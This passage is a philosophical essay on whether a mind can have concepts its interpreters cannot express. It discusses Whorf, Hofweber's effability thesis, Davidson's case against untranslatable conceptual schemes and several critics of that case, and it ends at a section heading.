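# Can a Mind Have Concepts That Its Interpreters Cannot Express?

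## What would it mean for a concept to be inexpressible?

A concept is a mental representation that can be part of a thought, as the concept of a prime number is part of the thought that seven is prime. A declarative sentence that expresses such a thought states a proposition, which is true or false and can be stated in different languages. A concept is inexpressible for a group of people if none of their words, present or future, could mean it. Philosophers disagree about whether any concept is inexpressible, and some doubt that the idea makes sense. The disagreement matters to anyone interpreting a mind unlike their own, such as that of a speaker of a remote language, a scientist from a past century or an artificial system.

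The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf (1940), in *Science and Linguistics*, imagined a race of people who can see only blue. The word "blue" would convey nothing to them, since they have never seen anything that contrasts with it. Their words for what they see would translate our "light" and "dark" but none of our colour terms. Suppose a visitor with ordinary sight tells them that some berries are red. They cannot say this in their own language, but do they merely lack a word that they could easily learn, or are they unable to have the thought at all?

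### Missing words and missing concepts

A language has a word gap when it has no single word for a concept but can express it with a phrase. This is the least interesting kind of expressive gap. English had no word of its own for *Schadenfreude*, but it can still describe pleasure at another's misfortune. As Enos (2022) remarks in *Philosophy and Translatability*, it hardly matters that English needs four words where German needs one. The accurate entries in online lists of "untranslatable" words are mostly word gaps. Hofweber (2005), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, likewise counts a property as inexpressible in a language only if no predicate of that language, however complex, expresses it.

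A definition gap is more serious. No phrase of the present language expresses the concept, though its speakers could learn a new term for it. Hofweber's example is the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi, which he assumes no phrase of ancient Greek expresses. A classicist might try to define the drink by its recipe, but Greek had no word for aspartame either. Greek speakers were still capable of grasping the concept, and a can of Diet Pepsi and a minute's explanation would have been enough to teach it to them.

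A complete gap would be one that no such lesson could close, because no extension of the language that its speakers could learn would express the concept, however much time and memory they had. Nobody can give an example from their own language, since saying in English that a particular property is inexpressible in English requires expressing that property. Arguments for complete gaps must therefore be indirect, and they are easy to confuse with arguments for weaker claims. Hofweber observes, for instance, that we have no reason to think English is the most expressive language possible, so future languages will probably express things English can't, just as English expresses things Ancient Greek couldn't. This is a good reason to expect definition gaps in English but not complete ones, since the Greeks could have learned our word.

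### How a language grows

Whether speakers can close a gap depends on what they may use to close it. In *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, Pruss (2025) distinguishes two ways of extending a language. A weak extension defines a new term entirely in words the language already has, as when a mathematics teacher explains "continuous" using "limit". A strong extension needs something outside language, such as pointing at a sample. A weak extension only abbreviates a phrase that already expressed the concept, so it can fill only word gaps. Speakers need a strong extension to close a definition gap.

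It can be hard to tell whether a language has been extended weakly or strongly. English speakers in 1600 could not talk about quarks, and physicists now do so easily. Hofweber offers two explanations. Perhaps the theory of quarks implicitly defines the word, so that a quark is whatever the theory truly describes. In that case, the word adds nothing new beyond the theory's vocabulary, and if older words can express that vocabulary, the extension was weak. Or perhaps physicists fixed the word's meaning using their instruments, so that a quark is the kind of thing that causes *these* readings. In that case, the meaning depends on pointing to particular readings, and the extension was strong.

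Pointing also raises the question of whether a language can express something that its speakers could convey only in the right surroundings. Hofweber answers by distinguishing three grades of expressibility. A property is *language expressible* if some predicate expresses it in every context, as "being Fred's brother" does once we have settled which Fred is meant. It is *factually speaker expressible* if some predicate expresses it in a context that speakers of the language actually find themselves in, as "being that guy's brother" does when the man is present. It is *loosely speaker expressible* if some predicate would express it in some context, even one that no speaker is ever in. Tasting better than Diet Pepsi is only loosely speaker expressible in Ancient Greek, since no speaker of the language ever encountered Diet Pepsi, but one with a can in front of him could have said "tasting better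 than this".

Enos makes a related distinction between translatability, which concerns what a language's sentences mean, and communicability, which concerns what its speakers can get across by any means, including gestures, drawings and pantomime. A translation that relied on pantomime would not show that two languages have equal expressive power. So a linguist who reports that something cannot be said in a language and a philosopher who insists that its speakers could convey it do not necessarily contradict each other. Enos adds that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because metaphor and shared background knowledge fall between the two.

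Pruss argues that some possible extension of human language can express anything a human can think. Suppose that Alice is thinking of exactly one fact. We can stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" states the fact that Alice is now thinking of. People can generally single out their thoughts in this way, so the same method can extend language to cover whatever else a human can think. Pruss does not apply the argument to every possible thinker. There might be a fact that only God can think, and in thinking it God would also think its infinitely many consequences. We might then be unable to pick out that fact from the rest in order to attach a sentence to it.

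The argument shows less than it may appear to, because the stipulation only supplies a sentence for a thought Alice already has. Her hearers get the sentence too, but if they did not already have the thought, hearing "Xyzzies" will not enable them to think it.

### Too long to say and impossible to say

The definition of a complete gap sets aside limits of time and memory, and an example from Hofweber's *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2016) shows why it should. Hofweber considers the fact made up of the distances between all pairs of grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, and a person who stated one distance every second would need roughly 10³⁰ times the present age of the universe. No one will ever state or think that fact, yet each part of it is easy to state, and the whole is just those parts joined by "and". Hofweber calls it *de facto*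 ineffable. He calls something *completely* ineffable if people could not say or think it even with unlimited time and memory, because minds like theirs cannot represent it.

Distance, like limited time and memory, is an accident to discount. Some objects are so far away that no signal from them has reached us, and on some theories of reference this means we cannot think about them individually. Hofweber does not count this as a limit of the mind, because we could have thought about them had we been closer. To test whether a truth is ineffable in the relevant sense, he imagines a creature that can represent it and has also mastered our language. The truth passes what he calls the incommunicability test if the creature could not communicate it to us however hard it tried. A truth about a distant object fails if the creature could convey it by telling us its name for the object.

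If we could add names for anything at all, the question would be trivial. The creature could name a whole proposition "Bob", and we could then say that Bob is true. Hofweber finds this unsatisfactory, so he lets us add names for objects but not for propositions or facts. He thinks the serious threat comes from forms of thought that we might lack. "The bridge fell because the cable snapped" joins two complete sentences with "because", rather than ascribing a property to an object. A mind that could only ascribe properties to objects apparently couldn't think it, no matter how many names and predicates we supplied. Humans have "because", but it would be rash to assume that we have every such device there could be. Hofweber calls a fact *structurally* ineffable if representing it requires a form of thought that we don't have.

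With these provisos, Hofweber states the *effability thesis*: everything is effable, meaning that for every proposition, people could make some utterance or have some thought with that proposition as its content. Jerrold Katz, an American philosopher of linguistics, used the word "effability" for a stronger principle, that every proposition is the meaning of some sentence in every natural language. Ancient Greek's difficulty expressing propositions about Diet Pepsi is at least an apparent counterexample to Katz's principle, but not to Hofweber's thesis, which is about human beings and not particular languages.

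### Referring, expressing, grasping, checking

The villagers who see only blue can already *refer* to the visitor's concept, as the concept that the visitor calls "red", and they can say true things about it, for example that the visitor uses it mostly of ripe fruit. Hofweber similarly points out that there is no paradox in talking about a fact that one cannot state, or in saying that one cannot state it.

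To *express* the concept is to use a term that means it. The villagers might adopt the visitor's word and tell one another that the berries are red. Arguably, they would then be saying what the visitor said, since people constantly borrow words whose reference others have fixed, which is how anyone today can refer to Socrates. Hofweber concedes that a predicate borrowed from aliens might be enough to represent a property but not to understand what one is representing.

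To understand a concept is to *grasp* it, that is, to be able to think with it. The villagers may grasp a little of "red" if they know that nothing is red and blue all over, but they don't know how red things look different from other things. If repeating a borrowed word were enough to close a gap, there could hardly be a complete gap, because any superior being could give us a word. So in the definition, *learning* an extension has to include coming to grasp the new term.

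*Checking* a claim means finding out whether it is true, or at least getting evidence about it. The villagers can ask two visitors separately to sort the same basket of berries, and see whether their piles match. They can also eat the berries that the visitors call red and find out whether those are the ripe ones. So people can test some claims made with a concept they do not grasp. Conversely, anyone can state and understand the claim that the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd, but nobody can check it. Hofweber gives this example to distinguish the unknowable from the ineffable.

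Whether the villagers' gap is complete depends on whether their eyes are part of the kind of mind they have or an accident, like living too far from a star. Hofweber holds our basic cognitive constitution fixed and lets our location vary, which does not settle how to treat the villagers' eyes, and he grants that "in principle" can be made precise in several ways. Whorf thought the villagers would need exceptional moments of seeing other colours. If they could have such moments, their gap is a definition gap.

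### How the question arose

Whorf studied actual languages. He argued that we divide up nature along lines that our native languages lay down, and he inferred a principle of relativity: people with the same physical evidence will form different views of the world unless their languages are alike or can somehow be "calibrated". His main example was Hopi, a language spoken in Arizona. He reported that a Hopi speaker does not say "I stayed five days" but "I left on the fifth day". *An American Indian Model of the Universe* (Whorf, 1950), published after his death, denied that Hopi had any words or grammatical forms that refer to time, a claim that later fieldwork refuted. In place of past, present and future, Whorf described two realms, one containing whatever is or has been accessible to the senses, the other containing the future and everything mental. He wrote that this metaphysics was "properly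 describable only in the Hopi language" and that his English description was an approximation.

Historians and philosophers of science also reached a similar position. Thomas Kuhn held that in a scientific revolution, words such as "force", "mass" and "element" come to apply to nature differently. The old and new theories are then *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no neutral vocabulary in which to compare them. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that it is hard to describe a way of talking that is not about objects, because anyone who translates foreign sentences inevitably fits them to the patterns of their own language. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, quotes all three as believers in conceptual schemes, which are systems of concepts for describing the world. Davidson identifies a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another,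 and he argues that we can make no sense of a language that cannot be translated into ours at all.

Davidson denied that concepts can be inexpressible. Katz denied it for a different reason, because he thought every natural language can express every proposition. The logician Alfred Tarski had earlier called everyday language universal. Enos counts Gottlob Frege, Edward Sapir and Roman Jakobson among those who held the related view that any natural language can translate any other. After reviewing the reports of field linguists, Enos judges that Katz's version of this view is not credible. Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel disagree with Davidson and Katz, and think that a superior mind could have thoughts that we could never share.

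Hofweber thinks that if propositions exist independently of us, we should expect some to be inexpressible for us, but that if talk of propositions only generalises over the sentences of our own language, the effability thesis is true. He accepts the second view, which he had defended in earlier work. In *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, Hofweber (2023) argues that human minds constrain what facts there are, though not what things there are. Eklund (2025), reviewing the book, notes that the case for this rests primarily on an argument about language.

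## Why does Davidson reject untranslatable languages?

Byrne (2023), in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, says the main thesis of Davidson's 1973 address *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* is that every possible language used by some population is translatable into English. Davidson argues for this by attacking conceptual relativism. According to that doctrine, what counts as real depends on a scheme of concepts, and people with different schemes may have beliefs with no counterpart in one another's minds.

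Davidson first suspects that relativists rely on the common ground they deny. They speak of different points of view, but two points of view can differ only if there is a common map on which to plot them, and that map would let us compare them. Relativists also describe supposedly alien schemes in ordinary words. Whorf uses English to convey what Hopi sentences mean, and Kuhn describes the science before a revolution in the language used after it. These observations don't refute the relativists, since Whorf had said that his English was only an approximation, and Davidson does not rest his case on them. He considers wholly untranslatable languages first, and then argues that a partly translatable language gives relativists no better an example.

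### From schemes to languages

Davidson needs a way to tell when two conceptual schemes differ, so he ties schemes to languages. People with different schemes speak different languages, but speakers of German and Italian share a scheme if each language can be translated into the other. He therefore identifies a scheme with a set of intertranslatable languages, and a difference of schemes with a failure of translation. The failure would be total if no substantial part of one language had a translation in the other, and partial if some parts had one and others did not.

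Someone might object that the mind has categories of its own, separate from those of the language it uses. Davidson thinks this doubles the problem, since we would then have two sets of categories and would have to ask which set governs thought. Others might hold that every language distorts reality, and that only a wordless mind grasps reality as it is. Such a mind would have no concepts, which Davidson takes as a reason to reject the idea. He thinks nobody could lose their language and still be able to think, so nobody can set their own scheme aside, even briefly, to compare it with another from outside.

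Davidson considers simply assuming that any evidence that we could never interpret some activity in our language is also evidence that the activity is not speech. He believes this, but thinks it has to be the conclusion of an argument. Assuming it at the start would make translatability part of the definition of "language", and a relativist could then give up the word and go on believing in alien conceptual schemes under another name.

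Davidson first offers some limited support for rejecting untranslatable languages. Speech requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright, for example, presents herself as believing it, and intends to. We could hardly attribute so specific a belief to a creature unless we could translate its words. If we can translate none of them, we have no grounds for attributing the states of mind that would make its noises speech. Davidson admits that the case remains obscure until somebody explains how translating words and attributing beliefs depend on each other, a question he returns to in the second half of the address.

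Davidson doubts that a chain of translations could show us that there is a language we cannot translate. Suppose that Saturnian can be translated into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, each well enough, but that the small inaccuracies add up so that Plutonian cannot be translated into English. We would still seem to know that Plutonian is a language, because the Saturnians translate it. Davidson asks how we know that they are translating. A Saturnian may seem to tell us so, but we are relying on our translation of *his* words. If what he calls translating produces nothing that we can put into English, we have reason to wonder whether we have understood him.

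This argument works against a Saturnian whom we know only through a shaky translation, but less well against the creature Hofweber imagined, which has mastered English and tells us that it can think something we can't. Davidson would answer that understanding anyone, even a fluent English speaker, requires interpretation, and Ernie Lepore quotes him to that effect in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998). But if the creature's English has been faultless on every other subject, it is sensible to interpret this remark in the ordinary way.

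### Changing what one holds true

Philosophers of science had described another way to acquire a new scheme. Many philosophers once divided true sentences into the *analytic*, which are true by their meanings alone, and the *synthetic*, whose truth also depends on how the world is. Quine rejected the division. Without it, there is no sharp line between what a word means and what its users believe about its subject, so a big enough change in theory is also a change in meaning. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued this way. On this view, speakers acquire a new scheme when they come to accept an important range of sentences that they used to reject, because those sentences no longer mean what they did.

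Davidson tests whether new words bring new concepts by imagining himself as Minister of Scientific Language. The Minister orders people to talk about physiological states instead of emotions, thoughts and intentions. Even if everyone complies, people may, for all the Minister can tell, be using the new phrases to mean what the old mental words meant, so that those who report on their nerves are still complaining about their feelings. He cannot tell from the words they keep or drop whether their concepts have changed. The exciting claim that truth is relative to a scheme then amounts only to the familiar fact that whether a sentence is true depends on which language it belongs to.

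### Organising and fitting

Relativists therefore need a way to tell whether something is a language without asking whether it can be translated. According to Davidson, they rely on a dualism between a scheme, which organises, and its content, which is there to be organised and is neutral between all schemes. Two systems could then both count as languages, even if neither could be translated into the other, because both stood in the right relation to the same content. Davidson calls this dualism the third dogma of empiricism. Quine had attacked the first two, which were the division between analytic and synthetic sentences and the idea that each sentence has its own empirical content.

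Davidson finds that passages from Whorf, Kuhn, Feyerabend and Quine describe a scheme as either *organising* or *fitting* something, which is either reality or experience.

Davidson argues that we cannot make sense of an untranslatable language by saying that it organises nature or experience. Organising requires several things to arrange, so one can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet apart from its contents. A language that organises nature must therefore pick out things in nature. If we can say which things, our own language picks them out too, and a good part of the foreign language is translatable. The same applies to experience. Sorting it into stubbed toes, lost buttons and sensations of warmth divides it as we already do. If a relativist replies that the foreign language sorts things we cannot specify, we have only the bare assertion that it sorts something,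 which gives us no way of telling the language from birdsong.

Fitting involves whole sentences rather than words, since evidence supports or undermines sentences. A theory may fit all the evidence collected so far and still be false, so relativists must mean that a scheme fits all *possible* evidence. Davidson holds that a theory that does this is simply a true theory, and that saying it fits experience or the facts adds nothing. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and no further item called a fact or an experience is involved. Allowing for disagreement over details, an acceptable scheme is therefore largely true, and a scheme different from ours would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

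Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, doubts that relativists must accept this. A scheme might give a mistaken picture of the world and still be a scheme, and Davidson offers no argument that the metaphor of fitting applies in every case. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, goes further and denies that a scheme can be true at all. A scheme, like a taxonomy, determines what can be asserted, and only the assertions are true or false. Both objections count against defining a scheme as "largely true". But relativists must still answer Davidson's question of how we would recognise an untranslatable language as a language, which is no easier if a scheme is a taxonomy than if it is a theory.

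### Convention T

Davidson thinks we do not understand what it would be for sentences to be true when we have no means of translating them. His reason is Convention T, a test that Tarski devised for theories of truth. It requires a satisfactory theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence *s* of that language, a theorem of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is a sentence of ours that translates *s*. For example, a theory for German must yield the theorem that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. For English, we use the sentence itself, so the theorem is that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Each theorem for English is trivial, but together they determine exactly which English sentences are true.

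A language has infinitely many sentences, so the theory has to derive these theorems from a limited number of axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives an example. One axiom is that "Schnee" means snow, and another is that an object satisfies "*x* ist weiss" if and only if it is white. A rule for combining the two expressions then yields the theorem about "Schnee ist weiss". With enough axioms and rules, an interpreter can work out the conditions under which any German sentence is true, including sentences nobody has ever uttered.

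Tarski's test, Convention T, does not define truth for languages in general, and each language needs its own theory of truth. Davidson argues that Convention T brings out what these theories have in common, and that it makes essential use of translation into a language we know. If a language cannot be translated into ours, we can write "*s* is true if and only if" but have nothing to put after it. A relativist who calls that language's sentences largely true is using the word "true" without the translation that, on Davidson's view, we need to understand how the word applies to foreign speech. Davidson concludes cautiously that there does not seem to be much hope for a test of radically different conceptual schemes that depends on separating truth from translation.

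Elsewhere Davidson followed Convention T less closely. Tarski had taken translation for granted and used it to characterise truth, but Davidson could not do the same because he wanted to use truth to explain meaning. In another paper of 1973, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he rewrote the test so that *p* need only be a sentence that is true if and only if *s* is. On its own, the new test is too easy. The theorem that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green passes it, because snow is white and grass is green. Davidson answered that a theory with this theorem would fail on other sentences. An axiom on which "Schnee" meant grass would affect every other sentence containing the word, and would conflict with the evidence of German speakers who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee!"

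This is a problem for the address, because if we understand truth well enough to build a theory of meaning on it, it is hard to see how we could have no understanding of it independently of translation. Perhaps the two positions are compatible. Even under the looser test, an interpreter has to find a sentence of her own for each foreign sentence, and has to do so systematically and in a way that agrees with what the speakers say in which circumstances. A theory that met those demands would in effect supply translations. But then the argument depends more on what an interpreter can do than on the meaning of "true", which Aune doubts has anything to do with translation.

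### The ketch and the yawl

*Radical interpretation* is the task of working out what speakers mean and believe from their behaviour and surroundings, with no prior knowledge of their language. Davidson adapted it from Quine's *radical translation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* says the name changed because one can translate one language into another without understanding either. Davidson also allowed the interpreter more evidence than Quine did, since she may know that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. But she still has only behaviour to go on. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses this limit in comparing Davidson's programme with that of the philosopher David Lewis, which is compatible with using facts about a speaker's inner mechanisms.

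Interpreting a speaker is hard because whether he accepts a sentence depends on two unknowns, what it means to him and what he believes. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome "yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted yachts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may mean by "yawl" what you mean and have misjudged the boat, or he may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for ketches. If his eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view, the second explanation is more plausible, so you reinterpret his word in a way that makes his belief reasonable.

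You can do this because you share the rest of English with him. A radical interpreter shares no words with the speakers, so she cannot translate them without knowing what they believe, or find out what they believe without translating them. Davidson thinks she can begin only by assuming general agreement. She matches each of their sentences with conditions that, in her opinion, obtain when they hold it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual example, in which a speaker keeps making a certain sequence of sounds when what the interpreter takes to be a rabbit is nearby, so she provisionally supposes that the sounds are about rabbits. She does the same for many other utterances and tests the results on new ones. When a result fails, she either changes a meaning or decides that the speaker is mistaken, until her accounts of his meanings and his beliefs fit together.

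Davidson's *principle of charity* is the rule that an interpreter must treat speakers as right, by her own standards, about most matters. This is a necessity rather than a kindness, because without the rule she would have no theory of what the speakers mean, and without a theory she could not identify their mistakes. She may still judge them wrong where she can explain the error. Charity also does not require her to maximise agreement. Davidson later called that a confused ideal and said that interpretation aims at understanding, in a remark that Turska (2025) uses as an epigraph in *Not agreement but understanding*.

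Lepore, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses causes to explain why speakers turn out to agree with their interpreter. Many chains of causes lead to any one utterance, and the interpreter has to choose one cause as what the utterance is about. She chooses something in the surroundings that she also responds to. The contents of a speaker's beliefs therefore depend on causes that speaker and interpreter have in common, so an interpreter could not find a speaker whose beliefs were mostly false, or mostly about things the interpreter could not respond to.

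Aune asks which beliefs the speakers must share. It would be absurd to presume that every speaker has a university graduate's beliefs about chemistry, architecture, botany and the history of music. Perhaps charity requires only naive, common-sense beliefs, but Aune thinks that other beliefs also matter to a reasonable conceptual relativism. This seems right, so charity shows only that any speaker we can interpret shares many concepts with us. It doesn't limit what other concepts the speaker has.

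### Different concepts or different beliefs?

Partial failure of translation looks more promising for relativists, because we might use the part we can translate to describe the rest. Davidson replies that there are always two ways to describe the rest. Suppose that the speakers firmly reject a sentence whose obvious translation everyone in our own community takes for granted. We can say that they have different concepts, or we can adjust our translations, here and elsewhere, and say that they hold a different opinion. He thinks that no clear line separates the two descriptions, and that no general principle or evidence can force us to place the difference in beliefs rather than concepts. Relativists therefore cannot cite such a case as a clear difference of conceptual scheme. Whichever description we choose, we make the difference clearer by expanding the language or opinions we share with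 the speakers.

Turska discusses a dispute of this kind, over whether plants are conscious. The two sides may agree about how electrical signals travel through plants and how well plants perform certain memory and communication tasks, but still disagree about whether any of this amounts to consciousness. Turska calls such a case an interpretative asymmetry, in which the parties interpret the evidence with different concepts, so more evidence may not help. On Davidson's view, nothing settles whether the two sides have two concepts of consciousness or one concept and two opinions about plants. Turska objects that these asymmetries are a fact of life and that Davidson's account of them is implausible. Still, an asymmetry like this one does not require an untranslatable concept, because each side can say in English what the other means, for instance that any feeling, however faint, counts as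 consciousness.

Wang describes a case in which two physicians cannot even disagree. One, trained in traditional Chinese medicine, explains a patient's painful spleen by an excess of yin. Wang thinks a Western physician would not call the explanation false, because she would not be sure that it asserted anything. If so, the sentence has no truth value from her point of view, and the two physicians do not differ over which sentences are true. Wang takes a similar view of other pairs, such as Priestley's phlogiston theory of combustion and Lavoisier's oxygen theory. The medical example is not entirely convincing, since many Western physicians would call the sentence about yin false. Even a puzzled one would know that her colleague is talking about a patient, a spleen and a pain, so most of what he says is translatable.

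Davidson may be right that no evidence can force us to decide whether a difference is one of beliefs or of concepts, but in most subjects a lack of decisive evidence would not show that there is no fact of the matter. Byrne points out that people learned of atoms from observable evidence, though observable truths do not determine whether there are atoms. Similarly, someone who learns what words mean by watching how people behave may be learning about something that behaviour does not determine. Byrne makes the point against Quine, but he quotes Davidson as crediting Quine with the lesson that verbal behaviour conveys everything there is to what words communicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson found this natural because he took beliefs and meanings to be patterns in what speakers do, not separate items to which an interpreter must gain access. On this view,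 if two interpretations account equally well for the whole pattern, neither leaves anything out. A philosopher who thinks of concepts as representations inside the head will disagree and want to look there for further evidence. Such a philosopher will think Davidson has shown at most that behaviour alone could never reveal a radically different set of concepts.

### Predicates without a match

Davidson grants that one language may contain simple predicates that no predicate of another language matches in what it applies to, though people who cite him against inexpressible concepts often miss this. We can point to such a case when the two languages are about the same objects. The villagers who see only blue and the visitor who sees red both talk about berries, so we can say exactly what the villagers' language lacks. On his account, failures of translation make sense as long as they are local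 and surrounded by enough successful translation.

Definition gaps, then, are not a problem for Davidson. In the kind of truth theory he favours, such a gap would be an axiom that the interpreter cannot finish. She gets as far as "an object satisfies this predicate if and only if it is" and has no word to add, so she must introduce one. He does not discuss whether she could always come to grasp the new word. The address does not rule out a speaker whose language is mostly easy for us to translate but includes a few predicates that no amount of teaching would enable us to understand. We would know from the easy part that the speaker was using a language, and we could list the berries to which she applied the difficult words. This gap would be complete but local, so an argument against wholly untranslatable languages does not apply to it. When Byrne says that for Davidson every possible language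 is translatable into English, we should add "for the most part".

The concession is about predicates, and it is less clear what Davidson could say about a missing form of thought, such as Hofweber's example of "because". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson's use of Tarski commits an interpreter to reading the structure of first-order logic, the logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some", into the language she interprets. In much of his other work, Davidson tries to show that English constructions that seem not to fit this structure actually do fit it. If an alien language had a construction that really did not fit, the interpreter would either force it into the familiar structure or fail to interpret it.

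Readers also miss that Davidson rejects the opposite of relativism, the view that all mankind shares one scheme. Byrne describes him as denying that there are schemes even partly disjoint from the one that all mankind shares, which suggests that there is such a shared scheme. On the last page of the address, Davidson says that it would be just as wrong to announce this. He reasons that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are different, we cannot intelligibly say that they are one. Even the claim that there is only one scheme assumes a division between scheme and uninterpreted reality. He thinks we lose no objectivity by giving up that division. The truth of a sentence remains relative to its language, but the behaviour of familiar objects directly makes it true or false.

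The claim that there are different schemes and the claim that there is only one are equally unintelligible, as Davidson holds, only if the word "scheme" has no clear meaning. If "a scheme different from ours" were instead a contradiction, like "a married bachelor", it would be a truism that there is only one scheme, just as it is a truism that all bachelors are unmarried.

### No incommensurable schemes, or no schemes?

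Davidson argues that no scheme is incommensurable with ours, and concludes that it makes no sense to talk of alternative schemes at all. Several critics think this inference is invalid, because schemes may differ without any failure of translation. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) accuses him of equivocating, and uses his own work to construct counterexamples to the step from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes".

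Aune gives examples of conceptual schemes that differ within one language. Zoologists used to classify snakes and turtles together as reptiles, which are cold-blooded vertebrates. Those who classify by physiology or DNA place turtles much closer to birds than to snakes. Philosophers have disagreed on a larger scale, about what the world consists of. Bertrand Russell thought it was a system of events, so that a chair was really a series of chair-stages spread out in space and time. Leibniz thought it was a system of monads, which last through time but take up no space, and that chairs were only a well-founded appearance. Aune says the two had different conceptual schemes, even though each could have understood the other's language. He takes a scheme to be a way of systematising a language for some purpose, for example by treating certain expressions as basic and defining the rest. Speakers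 can impose several schemes on the same language because it has none built in.

One can reply in Davidson's defence that he never used "scheme" in this sense. He took the word from the relativists he was attacking, and he explains that "incommensurable" was Kuhn and Feyerabend's word for "not intertranslatable". He says that for such relativists schemes differ only where translation fails. On that usage, two intertranslatable schemes are the same scheme, so showing that no schemes are incommensurable is already showing that no schemes are different, with no further step that could be invalid. This reading also fits Davidson's passing remark, in the same address, that our present scheme and language are best understood as materialist. He would hardly have said so if he had wanted to ban every use of the word "scheme". Quine accepted the equation of schemes with languages. Wang quotes Quine's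 1981 reply, which says that he could have written "language" wherever he wrote "conceptual scheme", and that by a very alien scheme he meant a language "awkward or baffling to translate".

The reply succeeds, but it narrows the conclusion. Davidson's argument is no objection to saying that Russell and Leibniz had different schemes in Aune's sense. Wang likewise concludes that Davidson refuted one notion of a scheme but not others. The notion he attacked still has some important adherents, however. *A Davidsonian argument against incommensurability* (2002) grants that some of the objections are formally correct, but maintains that they weaken the argument very little and that what remains still damages the thesis that past scientific theories are incommensurable with present ones.

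Wang also tries to rebuild the dualism of scheme and content to avoid Davidson's criticisms. Davidson had left relativists with a dilemma. If the content that schemes organise is free of all concepts, nobody can say anything about it, and if it already involves concepts, it is not neutral between schemes. Wang accepts that it involves concepts but denies that it needs to be neutral. For Wang, the content is ordinary experience of flowers, tables and other people. This experience depends on basic concepts, such as space, time and the identity of objects, which all human cultures share because of their common evolution. More specialised schemes, like those of Western and Chinese medicine, organise this shared experience differently.

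This form of relativism is coherent but mild. Wang's schemes differ only above a bottom layer of concepts that all human beings share, and anyone who has that layer can start from it to learn the rest. Wang says very little about a creature with a different bottom layer, except that our own could change if our evolution took another course. Davidson's original question of how we could tell that a creature was speaking would apply again in that case.

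A relativist might answer that we could find out whether the aliens have a language by learning it from them. Children learn their first language without translating it from another, and perhaps an adult who lived among the aliens could learn theirs the same way, including concepts for which English has no words. She would then know that it was a language, although she could not translate it. English would have an enormous definition gap, since its speakers could learn the alien concepts but could not yet express them in English. If Davidson's argument is sound, this is impossible, because the argument excludes every language that is wholly untranslatable into ours, whether or not we could learn it. So the relativist has to deny that understanding the aliens requires translating what they say.

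## Does understanding a meaning require translating it?

Anyone who says that some meaning lies beyond our language seems to be in trouble. If we understand which meaning they have in mind, it does not lie beyond our language, and if we don't, we do not know what they are claiming. In steps, the argument is:

1. Anyone who claims that our language cannot express a certain meaning must understand that claim.
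2. To understand the claim, they must understand the meaning.
3. To understand a meaning is to be able to put it into our words.
4. So if they understand the claim, our language can express the meaning, and the claim is false.

So nobody could both understand such a claim and be right. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this way against Kuhn and Feyerabend in 1981. He thought it "totally incoherent" to tell us that Galileo had notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. He added that if we could not interpret the noises other people make, we would have no grounds for regarding them as thinkers or speakers.

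*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) argues that Putnam's complaint about describing Galileo's notions is sound but rarely applies. The complaint applies only to someone who claims in a language that the same language cannot express a certain meaning, and who explains that meaning while doing so. Historians of science need not do this. In medieval physics, a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has given it *impetus*, and Feyerabend argued that this word cannot be defined in Newtonian mechanics. He argued this in English, which contains the vocabulary of both theories, so he could explain "impetus" without contradicting himself. The complaint has even less force against people who think translation between two languages can fail completely, because they offer no examples of untranslatable meanings.

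### Referring to a meaning

Premise 2 is doubtful, because we can often understand a claim about something without understanding the thing itself. The villagers who see only blue, for example, can talk about the visitor's concept of red. An object about which nothing true can be said does seem paradoxical, according to Hofweber, because saying this would be saying something true about it. Hofweber also points out that we can have good general reasons to believe that things of some kind exist, even if we can't give an example. We can know that at least two people in a crowd of 367 share a birthday without knowing who they are.

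McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, nevertheless argues that we cannot even form the concept of a radically alien conceptual scheme. He first considers whether we could do so by having concepts of the aliens' concepts. He rejects this because nobody can have the concept of the concept of red without having the concept of red, so we would share the aliens' concepts and their scheme would not be alien. He then considers whether we could merely point at an alien and say "that conceptual scheme". McGinn calls this a blank act of reference, in which we don't know what we are talking about. He compares it to Hume's view of causal necessity, on which our words may refer to something real even though we do not really know what they mean. He allows that alien schemes may exist, and claims only that we cannot conceive of them.

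McGinn leaves out descriptions, which tell us more than pointing does but don't require us to share a concept. Nobody can read Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but we can think about what a particular tablet means. We know that a scribe wrote it to record or convey something, and that anyone able to read it would find out what. The suggestion that it means something no living person could understand is far-fetched but intelligible. McGinn would reply that we only seem to understand this suggestion because we tacitly assume that the scribe thought much as we do. We do assume this, which is why we reject the suggestion, but we could hardly reject it without understanding it.

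A follower of Davidson could better reply that we can think of an unknown meaning as "what the tablet says" only if we have a general idea of what it is to say something, and that perhaps this idea covers only speech we could translate. McGinn similarly wonders whether "concept" is the right word for what goes on in an alien's head. So it matters whether our ideas of understanding, truth and language apply to anything we cannot translate.

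### Learning a language directly

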